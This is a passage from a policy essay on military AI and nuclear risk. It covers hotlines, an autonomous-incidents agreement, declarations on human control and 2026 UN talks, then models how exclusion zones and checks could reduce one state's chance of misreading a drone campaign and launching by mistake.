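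A hotline lets leaders ask about an event before they react to it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In A's campaign, a hotline would be most useful if a drone destroyed a nuclear launcher by mistake, because A could explain within minutes. A hotline costs almost nothing, but it only helps if the other side answers and believes the caller.

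Neither is certain. Shugart reports that China has often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, and seems to regard contact as a reward for less hostile behaviour. An apology would do little to reassure officers who expect an attacker to pass off each strike as an accident. A could support its explanation with the drone's flight records, but these might reveal how the drone finds launchers.

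### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their warships and set up regular consultations. The agreement described in their 2021 paper would set rules of the road for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. States could also share information about where they planned to deploy such systems and set up a hotline for incidents.

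The proposal avoids some of the verification problem by regulating what machines do, which other states can see, instead of how they work. States might agree, for example, that their autonomous systems would fire only if fired at first. If everyone followed that rule, two drones that met by chance would not start a battle.

The naval agreement is an encouraging but limited precedent. Horowitz now describes its effect on the risk of accidental conflict as mild, and Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. States also abandon rules that make a weapon useless. In the First World War, the old rules for attacking ships required submarines to surface and expose themselves, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

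Horowitz expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. Such an agreement addresses accidental escalation, whereas A's campaign would consist mainly of deliberate attacks that B misunderstands. A rule against firing first would not help once A had decided to destroy B's radars. The agreement could still prevent a clash that could start such a war, and officers who had already used its channels might find it easier to explain a stray drone.

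It remains a proposal, though there is some Chinese interest. In 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military cited the 1972 agreement as an example when he called for similar measures with the United States. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an agreement was feasible, according to the Founders Pledge report *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. One participant in the resulting workshop believed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

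### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far found it easier to agree on principles than on limits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (2022), Lauren Kahn had proposed a joint declaration on human control by the five major nuclear powers, arguing that it would require no concessions because human control had been standard practice for decades. That makes such a promise easier to obtain, but it also means the promise changes little about current forces.

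The promise is still useful if it discourages a future government from automating retaliation. But Horowitz and Scharre point out that a state that gave up automatic retaliation might feel more pressure to launch early.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States published in February 2023, covers military AI more broadly. Horowitz says that 60 countries have endorsed it and that it has begun to create shared norms. These norms would matter to B mainly if they led A to test its drones more carefully, because a general commitment to responsible use does not specify which radars A may attack.

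Most recently, on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties must agree to any decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

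Even a strict treaty, such as one requiring a person to approve every attack, might not prevent the misreading. Human approval would give A a better chance of stopping a mistake, but an officer could still approve a strike on B's long-range radar, and B would lose its warning. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026.

### Why human control is not enough

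A person can make the final decision and still be badly misled. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. Even if every launch decision is left to the president, the president may be relying on a summary that leaves out the innocent explanations.

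Williams questions what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. Kimball calls keeping a human "in the loop" necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to it. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks might keep a machine from sending a launch order, but a person could still send one out of fear.

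In the example of A and B, people already make all the dangerous decisions, so B could fully keep a promise of human control without changing the 2.6 per cent chance of a mistaken launch.

### State A's campaign with three measures in place

Suppose A takes the long-range radar off its target list and keeps its drones out of the forests around B's nuclear garrisons. Of the 54 conventional and six nuclear launchers A had planned to hunt, 14 conventional and five nuclear ones are in these forests. Suppose also that B requires its staff to look for nuclear preparations by A before B's leaders may delegate launch authority, and that A does not interfere with the satellites B needs for this.

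The table shows what B's leaders would believe as each measure is added, starting from the same 1 per cent and giving each sign the same likelihood ratio of 5.

| Measures in place | Belief in a disarming strike if staff treat the signs as independent | If staff treat them as one sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 5% |
| A spares the long-range radar | 20% | 5% |
| A also closes the forests | 5% | 5% |
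| B also looks for nuclear preparations and finds none | 1% | 1% |

With A's two exclusions, only the strikes on the air-defence radars remain as a sign, so B's staff have nothing to count twice. Drones in the search area give them little reason for alarm, because only one of the 41 launchers still there is nuclear. Without the exclusions, B's own rule would lower the mistaken estimate from 56 to 22 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent at which B's leaders would delegate launch authority. With all three measures, the estimate falls below the 2 per cent at which B would disperse its launchers.

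If A's drones still destroyed ten launchers, the chance of hitting a nuclear one would drop from 68 to 24 per cent. In exchange, A would let about a quarter of the conventional launchers fire before attacking them, and B could keep tracking A's satellites.

The exclusions could still fail if a drone strayed into the closed forests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this in a conventional campaign, and a 50 per cent chance that B would see drones there if A were trying to disarm it. A sighting there would then have a likelihood ratio of 5. Careful staff could no longer dismiss it as a normal part of the air campaign, as they could have before the exclusion. They would put the chance of a disarming strike at just over 20 per cent, enough for B's leaders to delegate launch authority. The chance of a mistaken launch by this route would be about 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent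 under the original plan.

B's rule is most valuable in that case. If its staff looked for nuclear preparations and found none, their estimate would fall from 20 to about 5 per cent, and the leaders would keep launch authority. But this depends on A keeping its nuclear forces quiet. If A put them on higher alert as a precaution, B's staff would find the preparations they were looking for. Even without a stray drone, their estimate would rise from 5 to about 29 per cent, and B's leaders would delegate launch authority.
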